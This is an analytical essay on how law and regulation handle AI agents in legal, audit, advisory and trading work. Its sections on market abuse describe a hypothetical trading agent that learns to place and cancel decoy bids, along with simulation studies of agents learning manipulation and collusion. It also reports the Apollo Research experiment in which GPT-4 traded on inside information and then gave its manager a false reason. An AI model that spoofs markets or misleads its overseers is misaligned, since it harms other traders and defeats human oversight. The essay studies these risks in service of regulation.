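Defining a reserved act as whatever machines can't yet do is risky, as a ruling about overtime pay shows. In *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), a lawyer hired on short contracts to review documents claimed that the work was too mechanical to count as practising law. A federal appeal court let the claim proceed, relying on the parties' agreement that a person who does only what a machine could do entirely by itself is not practising law. If courts generally defined legal practice that way, nobody could breach the ban on unauthorised practice by using software, because each task would stop being legal practice once a machine could do it. The ruling concerned North Carolina's definition and sets no binding precedent.

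The main national guidance for lawyers who use AI in their own work is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. It is advisory because each state makes its own rules for lawyers. The ABA applied existing duties, including competence, confidentiality, honesty to the court and supervision of non-lawyer assistance, to generative AI. It did not ask lawyers to check everything. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to reread every contract it later summarises.

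The ABA concluded that lawyers may not leave advising clients or negotiating their claims to AI alone, because those tasks call for a lawyer's personal judgement. A lawyer who lets an agent do either alone breaks the rule, however good the agent's advice is. For most other work, the duty falls on the supervising lawyer.

### The auditor's questioning mind

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of its investors. International standards require them to work with professional scepticism, an attitude that includes "a questioning mind" and alertness to signs of error or fraud. An AI agent can test every invoice where a human team would test a sample, and it doesn't get tired or want to please the finance director. It is less clear whether an agent has the attitude the standards require.

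The standards avoid the problem by placing the duty of scepticism on the auditor, meaning the firm and the people on the engagement, rather than on the agent. If an agent reports that the invoices are in order, the people must be sceptical of both the report and the invoices. The international standard on managing an audit's quality lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output despite signs that it is wrong, as an obstacle to scepticism.

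When a firm audits a UK company, the Companies Act 2006 requires a "senior statutory auditor", who must be an individual, to sign the audit report in their own name on the firm's behalf, so an AI agent cannot satisfy the rule. Under the Act, the individual takes on no extra civil liability by signing, so the purpose is presumably to make one person care about the result and to let investors know who that person is.

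A signature guarantees little if the person signing can't tell how good the tools are. In 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality.

### Online advice in Canada

Canada's securities regulators addressed human involvement in Staff Notice 31-342, their 2015 guidance for firms that manage clients' investments online. They gave online advisers no exemption from the usual rules. The firms they had approved were hybrids, in which software collected a client's answers and proposed a portfolio while a registered human adviser stayed involved in the decision and responsible for it. A well-designed questionnaire could replace a conversation with the adviser if it caught inconsistent answers and the client could reach a human.

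In December 2024 the regulators addressed the subject again in Staff Notice 11-348, which covers AI across the capital markets. They accepted that AI could support advisers' decisions but doubted that a system deciding by itself could yet reliably meet a firm's duty to choose suitable investments. They also asked the industry what role humans should have in overseeing AI and where direct human involvement matters most.

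Staff notices explain how regulators interpret the law but do not change it. The legislation requires firms to register, along with the individuals who advise on their behalf, but it does not clearly require one of those individuals to take part in every piece of advice. Read literally, it might let a registered firm's AI agent advise alone. However, regulators can refuse to register a firm or attach conditions to its registration, so in practice a firm that wants to advise online needs a human adviser. In the hybrid model, the duty falls on that person as well as on the firm.

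### How well reviewers catch mistakes

Most of these rules assume that a human reviewer will notice an agent's mistakes, but experiments on automation bias give reasons to doubt this.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All had completely reliable instruments, and half also had a computer that warned them of problems and was usually, but not always, right. When the computer gave no warning of a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for students with only the instruments. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

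Students are not professionals, but experience gives only partial protection. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The radiologists classified these shares of the scans correctly:

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
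|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The study had no group working without suggestions, so it can't show exactly how many errors the suggestions caused. Even so, a reviewer who misses more than half of the AI's mistakes is a weak safeguard.

Better agents could make the problem worse, because their errors would be rarer and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images resembling airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. A solicitor who has approved 300 good documents in a row is in much the same position as the volunteers who rarely saw a tool.

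Reviewers can also distrust AI too much and underreact to a warning that is worth acting on. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which auditors received evidence that contradicted a company's own estimates. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, humans and AI working together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Adding AI tended to help where humans were better alone, but adding a human tended to make the results worse where AI was better alone. This supports Young's suspicion about the checking solicitor, at least for tasks on which Garfield outperforms a solicitor.

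None of these experiments tested a professional supervising a modern agent, and laboratory volunteers have little to lose. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick addressed the low stakes in a second study, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They found that participants made fewer errors when held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. This is good evidence for Zetzsche and colleagues' belief that personal responsibility makes people more careful.

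Having a reputation at stake doesn't make people careful enough to rely on, though. Slaughter and May describe how Pinsent Masons, a large law firm, misled the High Court this year with the results of an AI search and then referred itself to the SRA. Its lawyers missed the error despite the risk to their reputations. But the court at least had someone to question, and the regulator has someone to discipline.

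### Blame without control

A person can be answerable for a system while having little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

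One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they rarely did. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion considered only those mistakes. Elish argues that automation helped cause them by leaving the pilots with little practice and then returning control at the worst moment.

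The same arrangement can arise in finance without a crash. If the brokerage's agent processes 3,000 money-laundering alerts a day and one analyst must approve them all in an eight-hour shift, the analyst has under ten seconds for each. The firm can show its regulator that a human approved every alert. If the agent wrongly dismissed some of them, the firm can also point to the analyst who approved those dismissals. The UK's reasonable-steps test partly protects a senior manager in this position, because the FCA would have to prove what the manager should have done. A junior analyst would have to rely on the firm admitting that the job was impossible.

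In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight and found that they give people tasks that the evidence suggests people can't perform. The policies may also do harm, because an agency can justify using a faulty algorithm by pointing to the human who checks it. Green would require agencies to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works, with the evidence open to public review.

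Green writes about governments, and a brokerage has no voters to review its plans. A financial regulator could still apply the main idea by refusing to count a human reviewer as a safeguard until the firm has measured how many errors the reviewer catches. Firms could easily measure this for alerts and legal documents by planting known errors. It would be much harder to measure for investment advice, because experts may disagree about which recommendations are errors.

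### What regulators now ask of the human

International guidance has begun to reflect these criticisms. In June the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the main economies, proposed a "menu" of 12 sound practices for financial firms that use AI. It took comments until 22 July, and a final version is to follow. The practices are not binding, but Skadden expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

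The tenth practice concerns human oversight. The FSB considers oversight meaningful only if the humans have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The analyst with ten seconds per alert has no ability to intervene, and probably little authority or incentive. Firms should also reward staff for the quality of their reviews and investigate anyone who always approves an agent's recommendations. A human would approve every decision only where accuracy matters more than speed, as with health insurance claims. Elsewhere, people might set the agent's limits, step in when it reports low confidence, or be able to shut it down.

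The FSB accepts that as the use of agents grows, humans can't monitor every decision in real time. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England made a similar point about agentic trading in June. The FSB suggests requiring human approval for transactions above a certain value and, in some cases, using AI to do the monitoring. Even then, it holds that firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability". Unless those individuals chose the monitoring system and can stop the agent, they are accountable for decisions they don't control, which is what Elish warns about.

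The banks and trading firms mostly like the proposals. Their global trade body, GFMA (2026), asked the FSB not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight, and argued that automated checks may work better for low-risk tasks. It also wants regulators to judge oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step formally exists. Green would agree with that, though the industry has an obvious interest in removing steps that cost money. Firms would show that the industry is sincere by measuring how well their reviewers perform and sharing the results with supervisors. GFMA also objected to the FSB's suggestion that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", preferring to focus on accountability and traceability.

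One of the FSB's case studies suggests a better use of human time. A large bank's agent looks for new fraud patterns in a system that monitors more than 80 million signals a day, and proposes rules for detecting them. Human analysts approve each rule before the bank applies it to payments, so they make a manageable number of decisions that each affect many payments. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and, according to the FSB, helped cut fraud losses by more than a fifth.

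The brokerage could copy this by having its advisers approve the agent's policy on which funds suit which kinds of client, and letting the agent make the individual recommendations. That would be a sensible way to control the agent, but no human would consider the widowed client's own case. The FSB also lists a right to appeal to a human as a form of oversight, which would give her someone to question if she realised that something was wrong.

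## Can there be market abuse when no human intended it?

A trading agent can mislead other traders thousands of times before anyone at its firm reads the logs. Whether this counts as market abuse when no one intended it depends on the country and on whether the case is civil or criminal. Some rules apply based on how the orders affected the market, and others based on what someone wanted, knew or suspected.

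### An agent that learns to cancel its bids

Suppose a firm trains an agent to trade oil futures, each a contract for 1,000 barrels, and rewards it only for profit. The agent has 100 contracts to sell and could sell them at once for $70.00 a barrel. Instead it offers them at $70.03 and enters a bid for 2,000 contracts at $69.98. The order book, which lists every order still waiting to trade, then looks like this:

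| Price per barrel | Contracts buyers want | Contracts for sale |
|---|---|---|
| $70.03 | | 200, including the agent's 100 |
| $70.02 | | 100 |
| $70.01 | | 100 |
| $70.00 | 100 | |
| $69.99 | 100 | |
| $69.98 | 2,100, including the agent's 2,000 | |

The large bid raises buyers' share of the contracts in the book from 43% to 85%. Other firms' programs treat the imbalance as a sign that the price is about to rise, and they buy everything on offer up to $70.03, including the agent's 100 contracts. Half a second after placing the large bid, the agent cancels it. The agent has earned three cents a barrel more than it would have by selling at once, or $3,000 in total.

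Nobody taught the agent to do this. During training it tried sequences of orders more or less at random and repeated the profitable ones. Large bids helped it sell at better prices, but when it left them in the order book too long, it sometimes bought 2,000 contracts at a loss, so it learned to cancel them quickly. The builders checked that it made money and stayed within its limits. The agent trades for three weeks before the firm's monitoring software alerts the compliance team.

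### What US law requires somebody to have intended

In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the US Supreme Court described scienter as a mental state that includes "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". It held that carelessness was not enough for liability under Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud. Courts that accept recklessness in place of intent define it narrowly. They require an extreme departure from ordinary care and a danger of misleading people so obvious that the defendant must have known about it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, has a similar rule that also covers reckless manipulation.

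There is a potentially important exception for securities. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the SEC does not have to prove scienter for some kinds of fraud in the sale of securities, including any practice that "operates" as a fraud on the buyer. If the agent had been selling shares in this way instead of oil futures, the SEC might only have to show that the firm was careless.

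The ban on spoofing in futures markets is harder to apply to the oil agent. It covers the 2,000-contract bid only if somebody intended, when the bid was placed, to cancel it before it traded. The CFTC said in its 2013 guidance that recklessness is not enough.

Prosecutors have proved intent against a trader whose orders all came from software. In 2011 Michael Coscia paid a programmer to write two programs that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. The programs cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, or as soon as the small order or part of a large one traded. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to work "like a decoy". On the Chicago exchange, about 36% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and he received a three-year sentence.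 In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit held that the evidence supported both convictions, including the jury's finding of fraudulent intent.

The firm with the oil agent would have trading statistics much like Coscia's, but no instruction to build a decoy and no code specifying when to cancel orders. Statistics helped convict Coscia because it is hard to imagine a person arranging such a pattern by accident. A learning agent gives the humans an innocent explanation, because it could have developed the pattern without their intending it.

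Prosecutors could pursue the people who built the agent, but a 2019 trial suggests that would be difficult. Jitesh Thakkar had written a custom trading tool for Navinder Sarao, who admitted using it to spoof. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped them. The builders of the oil agent did not even have a customer who intended to spoof, as Thakkar did.

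The agent's trading therefore probably cannot breach the spoofing ban while nobody at the firm knows about the pattern. But if the compliance team explains the alert to the head of trading, who then leaves the agent running because it makes money, prosecutors can argue that a human is now using it to spoof, and the ban applies to that person.

### Manipulation by effect in the UK and the EU

Europe's civil prohibition is in the *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, under which a person "shall not engage in or attempt to engage in market manipulation". Under Article 12, an order can be manipulation if it "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. The definition doesn't mention intent for misleading orders, and it expressly covers orders and cancellations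 by trading algorithms. The UK kept the regulation, with amendments, after leaving the EU.

British courts and regulators already applied the law without requiring proof of intent to mislead under the previous rules. In *Winterflood Securities v. FSA* (2010), the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that the regulator had to prove a purpose of misleading the market. In 2017 the FCA fined Paul Walter, a bond trader, £60,090 for posting quotes that led other firms' algorithms to follow him. It accepted that his failure to see that this was abuse was negligent, not deliberate. Walter still chose his tactics himself, so the case doesn't quite cover an AI agent using tactics that no human chose.

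Coscia had also used the strategy on a London exchange, and in 2013 the FCA fined him about $900,000 for it. The FCA described the conduct as deliberate, but didn't need to prove that to a criminal standard.

The oil agent's firm would have a weak case. The firm is a legal person, the orders were its own, and they made a balanced market look as though buyers outnumbered sellers by more than five to one. It could escape liability by showing that it had legitimate reasons and had followed a market practice the regulator accepts. But it would struggle to give a legitimate reason for a bid that its own staff can't explain.

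The firm's best argument is that the signal was true, because for half a second anyone could have sold the firm 2,000 contracts at $69.98. Whether a bid misrepresents demand seems to depend on whether the bidder intends to buy, which brings intent back in. Regulators can mostly avoid the question of intent by looking at patterns. The regulation's list of warning signs includes orders that change the appearance of the order book and are withdrawn before they trade. If 999 in 1,000 large bids are withdrawn as soon as the agent has sold something, the signal is misleading regardless of intent. The case would be much harder if a fifth of the agent's large bids traded.

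Parts of the regulation still depend on what someone knew, intended or decided. Someone who spreads false information is liable only if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. An attempt is hard to define without an aim, since a failed attempt may have no effect to measure. When a company manipulates a market, the prohibition also covers the humans who took part in the decision. No human took part in the decision to enter the large bid, so the FCA would have to argue that deciding to deploy the agent was enough.

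Criminal liability, by contrast, requires intent in both the UK and the EU. Under section 90 of the UK's Financial Services Act 2012, a person who creates a misleading impression of a market commits a crime only if they intended to create that impression, and the prosecution must also prove a further mental element, such as an intent to induce someone to trade. A 2014 EU directive requires most member states to criminalise serious market manipulation when it is intentional. So regulators in Europe can fine a firm for what its AI agent did to the market even if no human intended it, but a prison sentence generally requires a human with a guilty mind. Proposals like the FAIRR Act would have moved US securities law partway toward holding firms liable without proof of human intent.

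### Rules about what somebody knew

Other rules depend on knowledge. The Market Abuse Regulation defines inside information, roughly, as precise, non-public information that would probably move a price significantly if it came out. A person commits insider dealing by using such information to trade. In *Spector Photo Group* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held under the previous directive that someone who trades while knowingly holding inside information is presumed to have used it, although they can rebut the presumption.

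Large banks constantly hold inside information because their corporate advisers learn of takeovers before the public does. The banks can still trade because information barriers keep advisers' files away from traders. The regulation protects a firm if its barriers effectively ensure that the "natural person" who decided on the trade did not have the information. A similar defence in the SEC's insider trading rules refers to "the individual making the investment decision".

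Suppose a bank gives one agent access to its takeover files and trading account. The agent reads about a bid for a company and buys the company's shares. Read literally, the European defence might succeed, because no natural person who decided on the trade had the information. It might also fail automatically, because it assumes that a natural person made the decision, and none did. A court would almost certainly prefer the second reading, since a bank that lets the same agent read takeover files and trade has no effective barrier between the two activities. But that reading may also deny the defence to a careful bank that runs two separate agents, unless the court replaces "natural person" with whatever made the decision.

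The answer is clearer for the UK's criminal offence of insider dealing. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1993, only an individual can commit it, and only if they know the information is inside information. If no human at the bank knew about the trade or encouraged it, nobody has committed the crime.

Anti-money-laundering law sets a lower mental threshold, suspicion. Under section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a person working in a regulated business commits a crime if they know or suspect, or have reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting, that someone is laundering money and fail to report it. In *R v. Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal said that suspicion requires a person to think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that the facts exist, and that a vague feeling of unease is not enough.

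A brokerage's AI agent might give an alert a 30% chance of being money laundering and close it because the firm's threshold is 50%. A 30% chance is far more than fanciful, so a human analyst who held that belief would have to report it. If no human saw the alert, it is doubtful that anyone suspected anything. The duty to report also covers a person with "reasonable grounds" for suspicion, but only if the information came to that person, and the analysts never received it. Prosecutors could argue that it came to the company, which is also a legal person. Regulators have a simpler course, because the Money Laundering Regulations require the firm to have adequate controls. A threshold that lets the agent close such an alert before any human sees it is a poor control, whether or not anyone suspected laundering.

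### Whose state of mind belongs to the company

Under the American rule of vicarious liability, a company is generally liable for crimes that its employees, even quite junior ones, commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The Commodity Exchange Act has its own version, which treats the act of "any official, agent, or other person" working for a firm as the firm's act.

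The American rule still requires one human with a guilty mind. At the oil trading firm, a programmer might know that the agent can learn from how other traders react, a trader might notice many cancellations, and a compliance officer might see the alert without understanding it. Several appeal courts have refused to combine such innocent pieces of knowledge to find that the company had a guilty mind.

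To decide whether a company was guilty, British criminal law used to look only at people near the top, whom judges called the company's "directing mind and will". A new test has applied to every offence since 29 June 2026. According to Chambers and Partners' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a company is now guilty if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A 2023 law had introduced the test for economic crimes only. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that a senior manager is defined by their function, such as having a significant role in decisions about a substantial part of the business, rather than by their job title.

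An AI agent that ran a firm's whole trading book might fit that description of the work. But Parliament reserved the role for individuals, and the individual must commit the offence, including its mental element. The new test therefore makes it easier to convict a company only when a manager is guilty.

The offence of failure to prevent fraud looks more promising, because it is meant to make large organisations responsible for frauds that their bosses knew nothing about. It took effect on 1 September 2025 (Dechert, *The UK’s New Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence*, 2025). Under the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2023), a large organisation is guilty if "a person who is associated with the body" commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or those it serves. It has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

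The AI agent fails the first condition because an associate must be a person. Even if it counted as an associate, there would also have to be an underlying fraud. Gowling WLG's *New failure to prevent fraud offence* lists the main candidates, such as fraud by false representation and fraud by abuse of position. These require dishonesty, and false representation also requires an intent to gain or to cause loss. The criminal offence of market manipulation is not on the statutory list. Without an underlying fraud, the prosecution fails and the court does not reach the question of whether the firm's procedures were reasonable. The UK government's *Guidance for the offence of failure to prevent fraud* accordingly describes procedures for stopping associated persons from committing fraud.

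In the Fraud Act 2006, Parliament provided that a person can make a false representation to a device without any human receiving it, but it made no equivalent provision for a false representation made by a device.

The most detailed judgment on whose knowledge counts when software deals with software comes from a contract case. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to trade on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. The programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program had no market data. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange emptied the order book. The exchange's system then bought ether for two customers at the fallback price, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

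A contract can be void if one side knew that the other was mistaken about it. No human on either side knew about these trades when they happened, so the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) considered the knowledge and intentions of the programmer, Boonen. It asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to profit from that. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect his firm if something unexpected happened, so the contracts stood.

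The majority also extended the inquiry from the time of programming to the time of the contract. Someone who later discovers the problem but leaves the program running to exploit it can't rely on having been innocent when they wrote it. The same approach would suit the oil trading firm, where the important date may be when the compliance team received its alert.

The majority's reasoning depends on the software being deterministic, meaning that a given input always produces the same output. A trained neural network can also be deterministic once its makers stop updating it, but they never chose its outputs. The court looked to what the programmer knew because such a program generally does only what its programmer told it to do. That is hardly true of the oil agent, and a court that asked what its builders knew would find that they knew nothing.

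Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen himself had emailed the exchange the next morning about a "major" database breakdown. Lord Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords". His test would work for a learning agent, since any honest trader shown the oil agent's bids would recognise them as decoys. The test suits a civil court, which can reverse a trade, but a criminal court could not fairly convict people on the basis of what they would have known if they had been watching.

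The oil agent produces the following results during the three weeks before anyone notices, assuming that each country's rules apply to its trades:

| Rule | Mental state required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing | Intent to cancel | Impossible to breach |
| US rules on fraud and manipulation in futures | Intent, or recklessness under some rules | Falls on a human who ignored an obvious danger; otherwise impossible to breach |
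| UK and EU civil ban on market manipulation | None, for misleading orders | Applies unchanged to the firm |
| UK and EU criminal offences of manipulation | Intent, at least in most cases | Impossible to breach |
| UK failure to prevent fraud | A person's fraudulent intent | Impossible to breach |
| Duties to supervise trading and control algorithms | None | Apply unchanged to the firm |

The rule in the last row gives American regulators a fallback, because the CFTC can penalise a firm registered with it for poor supervision without proving that anybody spoofed. But a firm that trades only its own money may not have to register.

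### Whether agents really learn to manipulate

The gap in the law would matter little in practice if agents never found these strategies by themselves. Researchers have used simulated markets to test whether they do.

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, used a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by a process resembling natural selection. Each candidate was a list of 800 actions: buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. Each candidate traded in a simulated market with 900 investors, who responded partly to the share's underlying value and partly to recent price movements. The algorithm kept the most profitable of its 10,000 candidates, mixed and altered the rest, and repeated this for 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulated markets.

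The winning program bought heavily early on and pushed the price up. The other investors took the rise as a trend and kept buying, and the program then sold to them at higher prices. Mizuta repeated the exercise the way firms usually test trading programs, with prices taken from a fixed record that trades couldn't move. This time the algorithm just learned to buy shares when they were cheap. An agent can learn to exploit other traders' reactions only if its training environment includes those reactions.

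Mizuta ran the whole experiment once, and the simulated investors behaved identically in every market unless the program's own trades changed something, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. It is also debatable whether the winner broke any rule, because it made only genuine purchases and sales. An American court would probably call those trades manipulation only if the trader intended to move the price artificially, so the experiment may not have produced the manipulation without intent that it was meant to show.

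A closer precedent for the oil agent's strategy is a 2022 experiment by Byrd, cited in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), in which a learning agent discovered that spoofing was the most profitable policy. The other traders in that market watched the order book, so spoof orders could mislead them.

In Byrd's newer experiment, an agent learned by trial and error, with no instruction except to maximise its reward. It controlled two numbers, one for how many shares to buy or sell and one for how positive or negative a social media post should sound. A small Llama model then wrote the post. A second program read posts and traded according to their tone. Byrd ran both programs on five days of real order data for eight shares and one fund. When the first agent could post, its average profit was about 50% higher than when it could only trade,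 and the second program's losses grew. One of the agent's posts accused other traders of trying to "pump and dump".

The average gain, from roughly $533 to $803 a day, could be due to chance. Results varied by thousands of dollars between runs, and if the 180 runs in each condition are independent, the difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The second program was also easy to exploit because it could not learn to ignore the posts. The legal puzzle is still real, because the agent had no information that its second number controlled a message, and the language model had no information that anyone was trading on what it wrote.

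In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a working paper that first appeared in 2023, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated several traders at once. Each received private information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error how aggressively to trade on it. The simulated traders ended up trading more cautiously than traders in competition would, and shared higher profits, without communicating or being told to cooperate.

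The researchers found two ways this could happen. When prices contained little random noise, the programs could detect from the price that a rival had traded too aggressively, and they responded by trading aggressively themselves, which made cheating unprofitable. When there was more noise, the programs all wrongly learned to avoid aggressive strategies that had lost money through bad luck. Other investors lose out either way, but American antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and programs that independently learn the same mistake haven't made an agreement.

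A language model, by contrast, may know the law and break it anyway. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio. Its manager pressed for better results, and a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model knew that its managers disapproved of insider trading, but it traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of runs and then usually gave the manager another reason for the trade. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, so that rate is weak evidence of how today's agents behave. The model's private written reasoning, which identified the tip as inside information, is of more lasting importance to lawyers because Mizuta's list of 800 actions could not provide that kind of evidence.

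Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) suggests that prompts will be useful evidence too. Language models in a simulated stock market traded as value investors, momentum traders or market makers, as instructed, and explained their decisions in ordinary English. If an agent like that placed decoy orders, investigators would want to see its owner's prompts. An instruction to "create some excitement" before selling would be evidence of the owner's intent, much like the testimony of Coscia's programmer.

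This research was all done in simulations, but it may already affect how the test for recklessness applies to real cases. In 2019 a firm could have said that nobody expected a profit-seeking program to teach itself manipulation. A firm that now trains an agent only on profit, in a simulator where other traders react, and never checks for decoy orders is ignoring a danger that researchers have described for years. Such recklessness wouldn't be enough to violate the spoofing ban, but it could bring the firm within the CFTC's broader rule on manipulation.

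### Definitions of intent for software

A court could also look for intent in the agent. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, drew on English and American criminal law to write definitions that don't require a human brain. Under the basic one, a system directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- It could have acted differently.
- It can observe or infer the result.
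- By its own estimate, its action could cause the result.
- It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause it.

An intended result doesn't have to be likely. A sniper who takes a very long shot still intends to hit the target. A system also intends any step that is necessary to reach its goal. It "obliquely" intends a side effect that is almost certain to follow if its plan succeeds. Ashton's example is someone who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomb may well fail, but if it works the passengers will die, so the bomber intends their deaths.

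A further definition covers ulterior intent, the intent to do something later. The system must foresee a situation in which it would do the act intentionally, and must already be committed to doing it then. Spoofing requires this kind of intent. Once the oil agent stops learning, its policy is fixed and investigators can examine it. If it always cancels a large bid within half a second, or as soon as it has made its sale, it is already committed to cancelling when it places the bid.

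An honest market maker, a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell, is also programmed to cancel a bid if the price moves. In Coscia's case, the Seventh Circuit distinguished traders who cancel because circumstances change from those who never want the order to trade. To apply that distinction to an AI agent, a court would have to know whether the agent wanted its bid to be filled.

Ashton's treatment of necessary steps works better. The agent could sell at $70.03 only because other traders believed there was strong demand. The false impression was therefore a necessary step towards the sale, and on this treatment the agent intended it. That reasoning fits the UK offence, which requires an intent to create a misleading impression, better than it fits the American ban.

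The fourth condition of the basic definition is too broad for financial markets. A pension fund that sells a large block of shares expects the price to fall and could have sold fewer, so by Ashton's test the fund intended to push the price down. Ashton defends the condition by saying it describes how courts infer purpose from conduct. That inference is reasonable when someone fires a gun at another person's head, but not when an investor only wants to sell.

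Another difficulty is that many agents are "model-free", meaning that they learn which actions tend to be rewarded in each situation without predicting what those actions will do. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) compare such an agent to a person acting from habit, and argue that habitual acts can still be intentional. But they conclude that nobody can judge the agent's intent without the environment in which it learned. If the trading firm has deleted the simulator it used for training, the best evidence of the agent's intent is lost.

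Language models, by contrast, seem to encode a great deal of information about the world, but investigators can't easily check what outcome a model predicted. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that Ashton's definition and a rival one are both hard to apply without access to a system's goals and how it represents the world. They found no consensus on how to measure intent.

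Even a perfect measurement of an agent's intent would not give prosecutors someone to charge. Ashton accepts that AI systems can't commit crimes, and that an owner can't ordinarily be an accomplice to a crime that nobody committed. The definitions of intent would be more useful for establishing what humans knew. If a firm's own tests had found that the agent intended to mislead other traders, its managers could no longer claim ignorance. If they had deliberately avoided running such tests, a court might treat their wilful blindness as knowledge.

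### What would settle it

The factual half of the question is probably easier. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal to identify purposeful systems by checking whether they would behave differently if their actions had different effects. Investigators could apply this to the oil agent by retraining a saved copy in a simulator where the other traders couldn't see its large bids. If it stopped placing them, it had been using them to influence those traders. If it continued, the bids probably had some other use. Retraining is necessary because a fixed policy might keep placing decoys even when they no longer worked.

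Regulators could make this experiment possible by requiring firms to keep each version of a trading agent together with its training environment. Nobody would have to decide whether software has a mind, and honest firms could use the experiment to defend themselves when a pattern of cancellations looks suspicious.

The legal half of the question is whether a purpose found in this way belongs to the firm. In the UK and the EU, a civil regulator can usually fine the firm without answering this. In the US, the CFTC could bring a civil spoofing case against a firm whose staff clearly knew nothing about the spoofing, and ask the court to treat the agent's purpose as the firm's. The firm would reply that Congress chose the word "intent" and has never attributed a machine's intent to anyone. That is probably the better argument under the current wording. Most firms also settle such cases before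 a judge rules, so Congress may have to answer the question.

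## What does a fit-and-proper test check, and can a firm pass it for a machine?

A fit-and-proper test applies before a person gets a job that would let them do harm, whereas market abuse rules apply once somebody has traded. In the UK, the FCA or the PRA approves senior managers. Firms certify less senior staff, such as investment advisers, whose work could seriously harm customers or the firm, and they repeat the assessment every year. Both regulators and firms use the criteria in FIT, a part of the FCA's handbook.

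This process covers only people, so a firm can't put an AI agent through it today. But suppose the brokerage wanted to vet its agent as thoroughly as it vets its advisers, and worked through the FCA's criteria one at a time.

### The agent's record, item by item

The FCA's *FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation* lists 16 matters to consider, and the FCA's *FIT 2 Main assessment criteria* adds competence and debts. For most items there is something in an agent's history that the brokerage could examine instead:

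| Item | What it shows about a human | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal convictions | A court found that the person broke the law | Logs of unlawful acts, which no court has judged |
| Dismissals and forced resignations | An employer stopped trusting the person | Records of firms that switched the agent off, and why |
| Regulatory findings and justified complaints | How the person behaved in earlier regulated work | Cases and complaints about firms that used the same model |
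| Candour with regulators | Whether the person admits mistakes | Complete logs, and tests of whether the agent's explanations match its actions |
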